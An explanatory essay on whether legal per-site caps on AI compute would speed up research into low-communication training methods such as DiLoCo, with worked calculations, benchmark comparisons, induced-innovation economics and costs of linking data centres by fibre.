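# Would per-site AI compute caps speed up research into low-communication training?

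## What would a per-site cap limit, and why does training across sites matter to it?

A per-site compute cap is a legal limit on how much AI computing power one facility may hold. For example, a government might forbid any data centre from holding more than 100,000 of a particular chip, or the equivalent in other chips. A company could still own any number of data centres and train as large a model as it could manage.

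Low-communication training methods train a single AI model on groups of chips that exchange little data with one another. Developers have traditionally kept the chips for a large model close together because the chips have to keep combining their work. Where low-communication methods work, a developer can split the training among several smaller facilities, so a cap on each facility does little to limit the total compute used to train the model. A cap might therefore give companies a reason to fund research that would make it ineffective. But companies may already be funding that research, because it is hard to find enough electricity for the largest training runs in one place.

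### From one chip to a training run

The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that "compute" can mean either the hardware itself or the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. A per-site cap restricts the hardware.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces, until it does better on examples. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single operation on decimal numbers, and rate chips by their speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Speeds are commonly compared with that of the H100, a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia, so the size of a site with a mixture of chips can be given in "H100-equivalents". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis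 and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. It defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. The same chip runs at about 2,000 trillion FLOP/s on less precise 8-bit numbers.

A cluster is a group of chips with fast links between them. In ordinary, synchronous training, each chip works on its own share of the data, and after every step all the chips combine their updates before any of them begins the next. One slow link can therefore hold up the whole cluster. Links between cities are usually slower than links inside a building, so large training runs have normally required large sites.

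Suppose a law caps every site at 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, a site at the cap can do at most 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume they average 30% of that speed, or 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. In 100 days, the site would do about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume 50%, which they call realistic but optimistic. That would bring the site's total to nearly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

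Now let the company build ten such sites, as the law allows. If the sites cannot work together, the company can train ten models of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, and no larger one. If all ten can act as one cluster, a single model gets 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same 100 days. Real links will usually fall somewhere in between. With n sites, the size of the largest run is roughly

n × e × 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

where e is the share of each site's work that survives the linking. For ten sites, e = 1 means that the cap has no effect on the size of the run, and e = 0.1 means that ten linked sites achieve no more than one, so the cap is fully effective. Low-communication training is an attempt to keep e high when the links are long or slow.

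One capped site could also reach 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by running for 1,000 days, but few developers would wait nearly three years for a model while their rivals trained several. A site cap directly restricts training speed. It restricts the size of a model only to the extent that developers are in a hurry and cannot train across sites.

Some kinds of training depend less on those joins than others. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, judge that post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its main run, is particularly well suited to scattered chips. A site cap would therefore matter most to the main run, pre-training. They also distinguish multi-site training, which they call "distributed", from decentralised training. In multi-site training, one developer trains a model across several of its own or rented data centres, usually over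 dedicated fibre. In decentralised training, many parties pool scattered machines over the ordinary internet. A cap would affect the companies that do multi-site training. Volunteers with a few chips each are far below any plausible limit, though they could use any methods the companies published.

### Rules that resemble a site cap

Several other limits on computing power have similar names but work differently. To compare them, suppose a firm wants a single run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days and can afford a million H100-equivalents. The numbers in the rules are only examples.

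| Rule | What the law restricts | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Per-site cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents | Computing power at one facility | Build ten sites and make them act as one |
| Limit of 500,000 H100-equivalents on a firm's total | All the firm's chips, wherever they stand | Make do with half the chips and wait 200 days |
| Limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on a training run | Operations that go into one model | Give up the run, on one site or on many |
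| Registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Secrecy | Declare the chips and admit inspectors; one giant site is fine |

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes a US export rule, since rescinded, that capped total chip imports for a middle tier of countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. Each could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, and up to twice that if it aligned itself with US chip controls. The cap applied to each country as a whole, so a government could have put every chip in one building. Countries could also get around the cap by working with cloud companies that the US government had vetted.

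Treaty writers have mostly preferred limits on training runs. Scher and colleagues would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The capped site in the example would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under five hours, so their scheme is much stricter than a cap of that size. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* gives looser example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a finished model. One capped site would take about 190 days to reach Aguirre's training limit, and ten sites working together would take about 19.

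MIRI's draft would also require governments to keep every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, in declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. This is not a site cap, since the draft sets no ceiling on the size of a declared facility. The treaty's technical body could even order a country to move its chips into fewer places, because small sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres of 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those of 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. A strict per-site cap would push chips toward sizes that are hard to find, which may be one reason why designers of verification schemes have not favoured it.

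Proposals to cap the site itself are hard to find. The closest is another suggestion in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, that each chip carry a hardware-enforced list of the particular chips it may connect to, which "can cap the size of communicative clusters of chips". Ten linked buildings would count as one cluster under this limit. It would therefore prevent firms from getting around the cap by training across sites, as they could with a per-site cap, as long as the hardware resisted tampering. MIRI's definition of a cluster similarly includes separate chips that work together over a network. MIRI has also tested limits on the speed of the links, and its *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that such limits can distinguish training from the everyday running of models. A firm could satisfy either kind of limit at a site of any size, because both apply to the connections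 between chips.

The slowdown plans of 2026 concentrate on limiting total compute and on inspection. On the blog Continuations, *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of data centres each may add. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence by a decade, the main tool is mutual auditing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, this would let the United States be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in "white sites" open to American auditors, and China would have the same assurance about American chips. *5 Plan A Scenarios* describes the plan as centralising compute in particular countries outside the deal, whereas a site cap would scatter chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred to limit the total by heavily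 restricting the supply of compute, while letting research on algorithms continue.

Some campaigners go further and want to ban all new data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject this on behalf of the advocacy group ControlAI, arguing that it does not address the danger directly. They would prohibit superintelligence instead.

Even so, a site cap is a natural choice for a legislature. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the general case for rules on hardware: large-scale AI development needs physical resources, often in big clusters, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A building is easy to see and measure. A cap is "binding" when it stops a firm from building a site that it would otherwise have built. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects frontier training to require 5-gigawatt data centres in 2028.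 If that forecast is right, a cap well below 5 gigawatts would bind.

### What it would mean for a cap to speed research up

The effect of a cap is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Researchers are already working on low-communication training, so progress after a cap became law would not show that the law had caused it. In a hypothetical case where a method is ready for a ten-site run in 2028 with a cap but would have been ready in 2029 without one, the cap sped up the method by one year.

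"Speeding up" can also mean three things: a cap might increase the money, researchers and chip time that go into the research, bring results forward, or lead more developers to use existing methods. More effort may not bring earlier results if several firms duplicate one another's work or the problem is hard. Use can also grow without new research, since a firm that ran into a cap could lease fibre between its sites and carry on with ordinary synchronous training. Kryś and colleagues report that developers had already trained Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre, though the distances are not public. That is evidence of use, but by itself it is little evidence of how research would respond to a law. The strength of the cap depends on whether sites can act as one and whether firms make them do so, and extra effort matters only if it leads to that.

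One view is that a cap would speed the research up considerably. Nobody seems to have argued this in full for a site cap, so this is a reconstruction of the case. A binding cap would take away the simplest way to train a larger model. Developers would still want larger models, and linking sites would be the one quick legal route left, so improvements in linking would become more valuable to companies with plenty of money and skilled engineers. The closest published argument concerns evasion. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could split one run among several cloud providers to keep each part under a regulatory threshold, and that low-communication methods make this much more feasible, though they do not know how likely anyone is to try. Splitting a run would be legal under a site cap, which ought to make the motive stronger. The drafters at MIRI take the danger seriously enough to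 restrict research on distributed training in the same treaty, as MIRI's *Summary* notes. A more modest objection appeared in the discussion of *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan for avoiding human extinction from AI, where a commenter wrote that regulating large data centres does not easily block progress in algorithms. That comment implies that the research would continue under the rules, but not that the rules would speed it up.

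The opposing view is that a cap would add little, because limited electricity already pushes developers toward many sites. Kryś and colleagues expect power constraints to keep driving the adoption of multi-site training. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, disputes the common belief that large pre-training runs need one huge contiguous site. Its *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a 10-gigawatt training run that draws on the spare capacity of 23 existing gas power plants, with a data centre near each and a 4,800 km fibre network connecting them. (Epoch's "decentralized training" is multi-site training in the sense above.) Neither work discusses a legal cap, so the conclusion about caps is again a reconstruction. If the grid already forces a company to spread its next run over 23 sites, a cap gives it little new reason to do so. The argument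 is weaker for any company that can get several gigawatts in one place. Anthropic's forecast of 5-gigawatt training sites suggests that at least one leading developer was planning on that, although in the same document Anthropic asks the government to ease the permitting and power procurement that stand in the way.

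## How does low-communication training work, and how far has it come?

Ten capped sites training one model together can make less progress than a single site ten times the size, for two reasons. Chips can sit idle while data moves between sites. The model can also improve less from the same amount of computation, because each site trains its own copy for a while and the copies drift apart. Low-communication methods accept some drift in exchange for far less idle time.

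### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In the usual form of synchronous training, called data-parallel, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own batch of text. A gradient has one number for every parameter, which gives the direction in which to change that parameter and how strongly. Averaging the gradients at every step keeps the copies identical, but it requires the groups to communicate gradients as long as the model each time.

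If two sites training a model with 100 billion parameters send each other one byte per parameter, each exchange is 100 gigabytes, or 800 gigabits, and takes 80 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). If the sites do this at every step and the computation in a step takes 5 seconds, the chips are idle about 94% of the time. Finishing the exchange in 5 seconds would require a 160 Gbit/s link. Dedicated fibre can provide that, so low-communication methods are for companies that lack such a link or would rather not pay for it.

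### DiLoCo

Most of the later work builds on DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the procedure, which runs in rounds:

1. Every site starts the round with an identical copy of the model, its replica.
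2. Each replica trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps, for example 100. An ordinary optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters, does the updating.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from those it had at the start of the round: Δₘ = θ(start) − θₘ. This one list sums up everything the replica learned in 100 steps.
4. The sites exchange these lists and average them.
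5. A second, "outer" optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and applies it to the starting parameters. Every site loads the result and begins the next round.

DiLoCo's outer optimiser averages the replicas and also applies momentum, meaning that it adds in part of the movement from earlier rounds. Suppose a parameter starts a round at 1.00, and two replicas end the round with it at 0.90 and 0.80. Plain averaging would set it to 0.85, but with momentum, a parameter that has been falling for some time will usually fall further. In the original DiLoCo experiments, momentum produced much better models than plain averaging did. The theory behind it is limited because, as Charles and colleagues point out, the averaged changes are not, in general, the gradient of any function, so researchers have had to learn by experiment which settings work.

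In the example, 100 steps take 500 seconds and the exchange still takes 80, so the chips are idle about 14% of the time. With 500 steps per round, idle time falls to 3%, but the replicas have more time to drift apart.

These figures are for two sites. Sites commonly average their lists by passing partial sums around a ring, so each of n sites has to send 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the model, or 1.8 times for ten sites. With ten sites, the idle share rises to 97% if they exchange at every step and to 22% if they exchange every 100 steps.

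### Training while the data travel

DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but each one is as large as before, and every replica stops training until it is over. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. Replicas keep training while the data are in transit and apply the merged update a few steps late. The method also divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and sends them at different times. Each fragment still crosses the link once per round, but the link carries a series of small loads instead of one large one.

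The example needs both changes. A full exchange lasts 80 seconds, or 16 steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that Streaming DiLoCo's developers recommend a delay of no more than 5 steps, because the model keeps changing while the update is being merged. If the model is split into 20 fragments of 5 gigabytes, each fragment takes 4 seconds to send, which is less than one step. Sending one fragment every fifth step keeps the link busy 16% of the time, and no chip has to wait. With ten sites, a fragment takes about 7 seconds, still well within the recommended 5 steps.

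Overlap seems to work poorly without the fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports trying it in a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a delay of 5 steps, after checking the details with Streaming DiLoCo's developers. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. The paper concludes that sending the model in fragments is crucial to keeping training stable.

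Douillard, Donchev and colleagues also simulated how fast the links would have to be for chips to spend 95% of their time computing. Ordinary training needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, while their full method needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s at all three sizes. Their method's requirement barely grows with model size because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for sending. The simulation covered only the links between data centres, and the team's real training runs were much smaller, with two replicas and at most 4 billion parameters.

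### Sending fewer bits

Rounding the numbers also shortens an exchange. Computers often store each number in 32 bits, and Streaming DiLoCo sends it in 4. The example already assumes 8 bits, so going to 4 would halve the exchange to 40 seconds. Rounding below 4 bits has so far worked badly in Google's tests. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 2 billion parameters on unseen text. Compared with 16-bit updates, 4-bit updates raised its error by 0.09%, 2-bit by 32% and 1-bit by 83%.

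A site can also send only the largest changes. DeMo, a method from the startup Nous Research, prioritizes large updates and lets small ones build up until they are big enough to send (Epoch AI, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, 2025). SparseLoCo applies a similar idea to DiLoCo's rounds. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues divide the list of changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and send only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each site stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small changes are delayed rather than lost. This correction, called error feedback, is probably why 2-bit values work here but failed in Google's test of simple rounding.

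At that rate, a site's update for the 100-billion-parameter model would be about 2.7 gigabytes and take about 2 seconds to send over the 10 Gbit/s link. The saving is smaller with many sites because different sites pick different numbers to send. Partial sums of their updates therefore don't stay compact, and every site has to download every other site's update. That takes about 20 seconds with ten sites and would take more than three minutes with a hundred.

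### Splitting the model between sites

All of these methods keep a full copy of the model at every site. During training, a model with 100 billion parameters and its optimiser state take up about 1,200 gigabytes, the memory of about 15 H100s. That is too much for a volunteer with one graphics card, but a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has room for a far larger model.

Another startup, Pluralis Research, therefore splits the model itself. One machine holds the first few layers and passes its intermediate results to the machine that holds the next few. Epoch AI points out that this becomes easier as models grow, because doubling a layer's width doubles the amount of data to pass on but quadruples the computation. Pluralis also compressed the intermediate results by up to 100 times and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. Kryś and colleagues list as an open question whether splitting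 a model can yield savings similar to DiLoCo's. The question matters little for a company under a per-site cap, unless the cap is so low that one site cannot hold the model.

### Merging without waiting for the slowest site

Streaming DiLoCo keeps all the replicas in step, so one slow or broken site can hold up the rest. Google's 2026 method, Decoupled DiLoCo, drops that requirement. Each replica trains continuously and sends its fragments to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer can merge a fragment without waiting for every replica. It gives late ones a short grace period, at most one training step in most of the experiments, then merges what has arrived. Replicas that have processed more text since the last merge get more weight. A site that has been offline copies the current state from a working one and rejoins.

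Douillard, Rush and colleagues designed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to cope with hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year, a run on 1.2 million chips suffers a failure about every 26 seconds. In their simulation of that case, eight decoupled replicas spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue on fewer chips when some fail. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives 27% for ordinary training, which matches the paper's figure for a system that cannot continue on fewer chips. In real experiments, the team used thousands of chips at most and shrank the batches of text to imitate the loss of chips.

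In the test closest to what a capped company would do, Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight replicas spread over four regions of the United States, using real links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training ran at about the same speed as the same method inside one data centre, because each exchange fitted within a single training step. Google also reports that it ran more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same links, but calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the ordinary run, as a company would for a serious effort.

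### What the savings cost in quality

Charles and colleagues have made the most careful measurements of how much drift harms training. They trained models of several sizes with ordinary data-parallel training and with DiLoCo merging every 30 steps, using the same amount of text for both. They compared the loss, a measure of a model's errors on text it has not seen. The table gives the change in loss when DiLoCo replaces ordinary training; a plus sign means DiLoCo did worse.

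| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as the model grows. From these trends, the researchers predicted that two replicas would beat ordinary training above a few billion parameters, and their runs at 4 and 10 billion matched the prediction. Part of the gain comes from the outer optimiser, which a company with one large site could also use. A single replica with an outer optimiser beat ordinary training at every size. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight replicas were 1.5% worse than that single replica, compared with 1.1% worse than ordinary training.

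A 1% gap in loss corresponds to a much larger gap in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. Epoch AI interprets the results of Charles and colleagues to mean that going from one replica to eight is like cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. The table can be used to check this roughly. In the ordinary runs, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took about 3.4 times the compute and cut the loss by about 5%. By interpolation, the 2.4-billion-parameter model trained on eight replicas matched an ordinary one trained with about 1.25 times less compute. The same calculation at 180 million parameters gives about 1.55. Epoch's figure therefore looks right for small models and somewhat high for larger ones.

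Epoch also extrapolates to 10,000 replicas and estimates that efficiency would fall by a factor of 6, which matches a loss of a factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in replicas. It calls this estimate naive, and nobody has tested close to that many replicas. At the same rate, ten sites would lose a factor of about 1.6, so ten capped sites would do the useful work of 6.4, and the largest 100-day run in the earlier example would reach about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁷. If efficiency falls by a factor of only 1.25 for each eightfold increase, the ten sites would do the work of nearly eight. Either way, the cap would lose most of its effect on the size of the run, provided that the trend holds for models far larger than those tested.

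Google's newer results are similar. A 9-billion-parameter model trained using Decoupled DiLoCo with eight replicas averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for ordinary training. On benchmarks with images, it averaged 55.3%, compared with 56.2% for ordinary training. A 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 16 replicas than with eight.

### The largest runs so far

The largest published low-communication runs are decentralised. INTELLECT-1, from the startup Prime Intellect, used DiLoCo with 8-bit updates on up to 112 H100s. Its machines trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and Lidin and colleagues put the average exchange at 8.3 minutes, so the chips were training about 82% of the time.

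Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues finished in 2026, is seven times as large. Up to 20 participants trained it at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and exchanged SparseLoCo updates every 30 steps over links of no more than 500 megabits per second. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of exchange, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. Anyone could join, so a program checked whether each contribution improved the model, and a blockchain system rewarded the useful ones. In March 2026 the team called it the largest run of its kind.

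The next table compares these runs with two models trained in ordinary clusters. The FLOP figures use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage.

| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag |
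|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | over the internet | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | in one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | in one cluster | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% |

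Covenant-72B roughly matches the two cluster-trained models, but its training data and recipe differed from theirs, so the scores don't show how much the method itself affected quality. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, and later models of that size are much better. Consilience, which Nous Research trained with DeMo, scored about the same as random guessing on MMLU's four-choice questions. That may have been caused by the data or the recipe rather than by DeMo.

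All of these runs are small by the standards of a leading company. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute that one capped site in the earlier example could supply in 100 days. Google's test is closer to a company's situation, because one developer trained across several of its own regions, but its model was even smaller, at 12 billion parameters.

### Why reinforcement learning needs less bandwidth

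In pre-training, every chip helps compute gradients, which the sites have to merge. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into writing the attempts, and sites that only do this have no gradients to exchange. They need a recent copy of the model and send back text.

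The text of a 10,000-token attempt takes about 40 kilobytes, so a million attempts take 40 gigabytes, less than half of one gradient exchange in the example. The new copy of the model is large, but it travels in only one direction, and the sites can keep writing attempts with the old copy until it arrives. Epoch AI reports that developers often generate attempts with a model two to five updates old.

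Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, in this way on more than 800 machines, using four times as much compute to write attempts as to update the model. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 scored lower on later benchmarks than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether distributed training was the cause. The run is good evidence that distant machines can share the work, but only weak evidence about the quality of the resulting model. A capped company could update the model at one site and write attempts at its others without any new training method, so a cap gives it little reason to fund research in this area.

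### What remains unsolved

A cap can speed up only discoveries that researchers have not yet made. For a company with a few large sites and ordinary commercial links, the problem of sites waiting for each other's data looks largely solved, at least in simulations and modest-sized runs. The harder questions are about the quality of the trained models.

One limit is how many replicas a run can have. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the updates from different replicas point in almost unrelated directions, so averaging them cancels much of each. With 16 replicas, the average is only about a quarter as long as a single update. They now average the lengths and directions separately, which raised the 16-replica model's score on image benchmarks from 28.2% to 33.6%, still below the eight-replica model's 37.6%. They expect larger models and more training text to close the gap, but they have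 not shown this. A company with a million H100-equivalents would need ten replicas under a per-site cap of 100,000 and a hundred under a cap of 10,000, so a stricter cap would leave more research to do.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes DiLoCo's merging step as still heavy on bandwidth and easily disrupted by slow or failing machines. It instead lets replicas agree only approximately and does part of the mixing while they train. This kept chips much busier, but in some tests the models learned less well than with DiLoCo. Epoch AI adds that many communication-saving methods have never been tried together or at scale, and expects some to fail.

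The largest gap in this evidence is that the models tested are much smaller than those that leading companies train. The careful comparisons with ordinary training stop at about 10 billion parameters. Google's tests of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, stop at 3.8 billion active parameters. Covenant-72B is larger, but there is no matching model trained in the ordinary way on the same data. A proper test at the scale of one capped site's 100-day run would need two runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one with each method, and only the largest developers could afford that.

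## Why might a cap redirect research, and how strong would the incentive be?

A per-site cap might give the largest developers a reason to test low-communication training at full scale. Economists call it "induced innovation" when companies redirect research toward saving an input that has become scarcer or more expensive, and a binding cap would make computing power at any one site scarcer. The strength of the incentive would depend mostly on a capped company's alternatives. The main one, connecting its sites with fibre and training synchronously as usual, looks cheap for the largest runs.

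### Scarcity as a spur to invention

In 1932 the British economist John Hicks wrote that a change in relative prices is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", aimed at using less of whatever has become expensive. He was explaining why so many inventions saved labour and so few saved capital, in the chapter *Distribution and Economic Progress* of his book *The Theory of Wages*. He argued that capital had grown faster than labour in Europe for several centuries, which made labour relatively expensive.

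Hicks listed three ways an economy adjusts when an input becomes more expensive, and each has a counterpart under a site cap. Producers can make more of the goods that need little of that input, as a capped AI company could by moving chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning, which does not need one big site. They can adopt known methods that were not profitable before, as a company would if it leased fibre between its sites. Or they can search for new methods, which here means research into low-communication training. A company could therefore change its behaviour a great deal under a cap without doing any of this research.

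Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) added a second force, the "market size effect", which encourages inventions that help abundant inputs. The "price effect" encourages inventions that help scarce ones. Acemoglu's 2014 lecture slides, *Directed Technological Change*, explain both effects through profit. A technology is more profitable to develop if the goods it produces sell for higher prices, or if more people can use it.

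Under a cap, computing power would be scarce at any one site but abundant across many legal sites. The price effect would favour research that gets more training out of each capped site, such as work on more efficient algorithms. The market size effect would favour research that makes many sites useful together, which is the purpose of low-communication training. The strength of both effects depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. The theory therefore predicts that companies would put less effort into methods that need one huge site, but not how much of that effort would go into linking sites.

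### The worry in five steps

The claim that a site cap would speed up the research that defeats it has five parts:

1. The cap binds.
2. The companies it stops still want training runs too large for one capped site.
3. Better low-communication methods are the cheapest way to get such runs.
4. Companies do more research when the reward for it rises.
5. The results spread, so that other companies and countries can use them too.

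Companies have little to gain from better low-communication training methods if the cap doesn't limit the training they want to do, or if linking sites with fibre is cheaper than research. If a company keeps its research results private, the cap becomes less restrictive for that company alone.

### Would the cap bind, and would companies still want larger runs?

Whether a cap binds depends on its level. The 72-chip Nvidia racks in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design each perform 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and draw about 200 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads. Each rack is equivalent to about 180 H100s, so a site at the example cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold about 556 racks and need roughly 110 megawatts. When Epoch published the design, xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had 350 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene had 240, and both companies planned to go beyond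 a gigawatt. Both sites were already well above 110 megawatts, so a cap at this level would almost certainly have stopped the expansions.

A cap of several gigawatts would restrict companies much less. Epoch expects them to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to spread clusters of more than 10 gigawatts across sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

Companies seem to want larger runs. Epoch projects training clusters of 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Such a cluster could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times as much as the largest run when Epoch did its analysis. But Epoch also expects much of this computing to go into generating synthetic training data and into reinforcement learning, which are easier to divide among sites. A company that could get most of what it wanted from that work would lose less under a cap and would spend less to get around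 it. Demand for better methods of linking sites therefore comes mainly from pre-training, and nobody knows how much companies will spend on pre-training in a few years.

### What a capped company would pay for a better method

A simple model helps here. Suppose that a training run would cost R dollars at one large site, but the cap forces the company to use several. It has three options:

- It can use today's low-communication methods, which need p times as much computing for the same result. The extra cost is (p − 1)R.
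- It can connect the sites with fibre and train synchronously. If this lengthens the run by a fraction t, the extra cost is tR + N, where N is the part of the network's cost that the company charges to this run.
- It can give up the larger run and lose W, the profit it expected from it.

The company picks the cheapest, so the cap costs it

L = min{ (p − 1)R, tR + N, W }.

A new method that linked the sites with no penalty would save the company L on each run, so L is the most it would pay per run for the method, however large the penalty p is. If the cap does not bind, L is zero.

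For "non-drastic" inventions, which do not give the inventor a monopoly, *The Simple Microeconomics of Induced Innovation* also models the inventor's reward as the total saving in variable costs minus the spending on research. *Adopt or Innovate* (Calel, 2020) applies similar reasoning to companies that have to pay for their pollution. A company first adopts any existing equipment that costs less than the pollution permits it would otherwise buy. A new invention is then worth only what it saves on the remaining bill.

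The shadow price of a cap is the amount by which L falls when the law allows one more unit of computing power at each site. Like L, it depends on the cheapest alternative.

### What it costs to connect the sites with fibre

Epoch's design for a 4,800 km fibre ring shows how cheap the fibre option could be. The ring joins 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States, each plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together, the sites hold about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million chips. They train one model synchronously, so there are no replicas to drift apart and the model loses no quality.

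The difficulty is to exchange the gradients quickly enough. Epoch imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for any one token, and 2,000 trillion tokens of training text. It works out the timing as follows:

1. Beyond a certain "critical" batch size, adding more text to each step helps little. Epoch puts that size at 1.1 billion tokens, which means about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can take about 4.8 seconds.
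2. Epoch allows 5% of that, or about 250 milliseconds, for the exchange.
3. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a signal needs 24 milliseconds to go round the ring.
4. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Links of 6 petabits per second can carry them in about 190 milliseconds.

The total is a little under 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips did nothing else during the exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

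Each link would carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times as much as the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. But most of the cost of a long link is digging the trench, at about $53,000 per kilometre. The 120 pairs of fibres and their casing add only $6,700 per kilometre. Laying the whole ring would cost about $290 million and the switches at the 23 sites about $120 million, for a total of roughly $410 million. That is less than 0.2% of the roughly $240 billion the company would spend anyway, with about $90 billion going to buildings and $150 billion to racks.

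The timing depends on a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which Epoch estimated by extending a published trend to a far larger run. DeepSeek trained v3 with batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the critical batch size were half Epoch's estimate, each step would last 2.4 seconds and the same network would lengthen the run by about 9%. The company could get back to 5% by doubling the capacity of the links, which would cost only about $150 million more because it would already have dug the trenches.

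Other problems with splitting training across sites are harder to price. Epoch lists permits for digging across several states, more points at which a long network can fail, and more complicated engineering. It also notes that a single campus can run any method that works across sites, while some future method might need links that only a single campus can provide. For these reasons, Epoch expects companies to prefer one large site whenever they can get it. A cap would rule that out, and companies would then have to weigh fibre between sites against research into low-communication training.

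Fibre has the advantage that it already works. Epoch reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several buildings near one another, and that Nvidia tested a similar approach on a 340-billion-parameter model with two data centres 1,000 km apart. Neither used close to 23 sites, but a company would start from working systems.

The design would not comply with a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, because even its smallest site holds about 275,000. Under that cap, the same 10 gigawatts would need about 92 sites. Four times as many sites would need four times as many switches, so if the ring stayed the same length, the network would cost about $770 million, which is still only about 0.3% of the total cost. Each site's racks could send about 16 petabits per second to the outside, and its two links in the ring would use 12, which is tight but possible.

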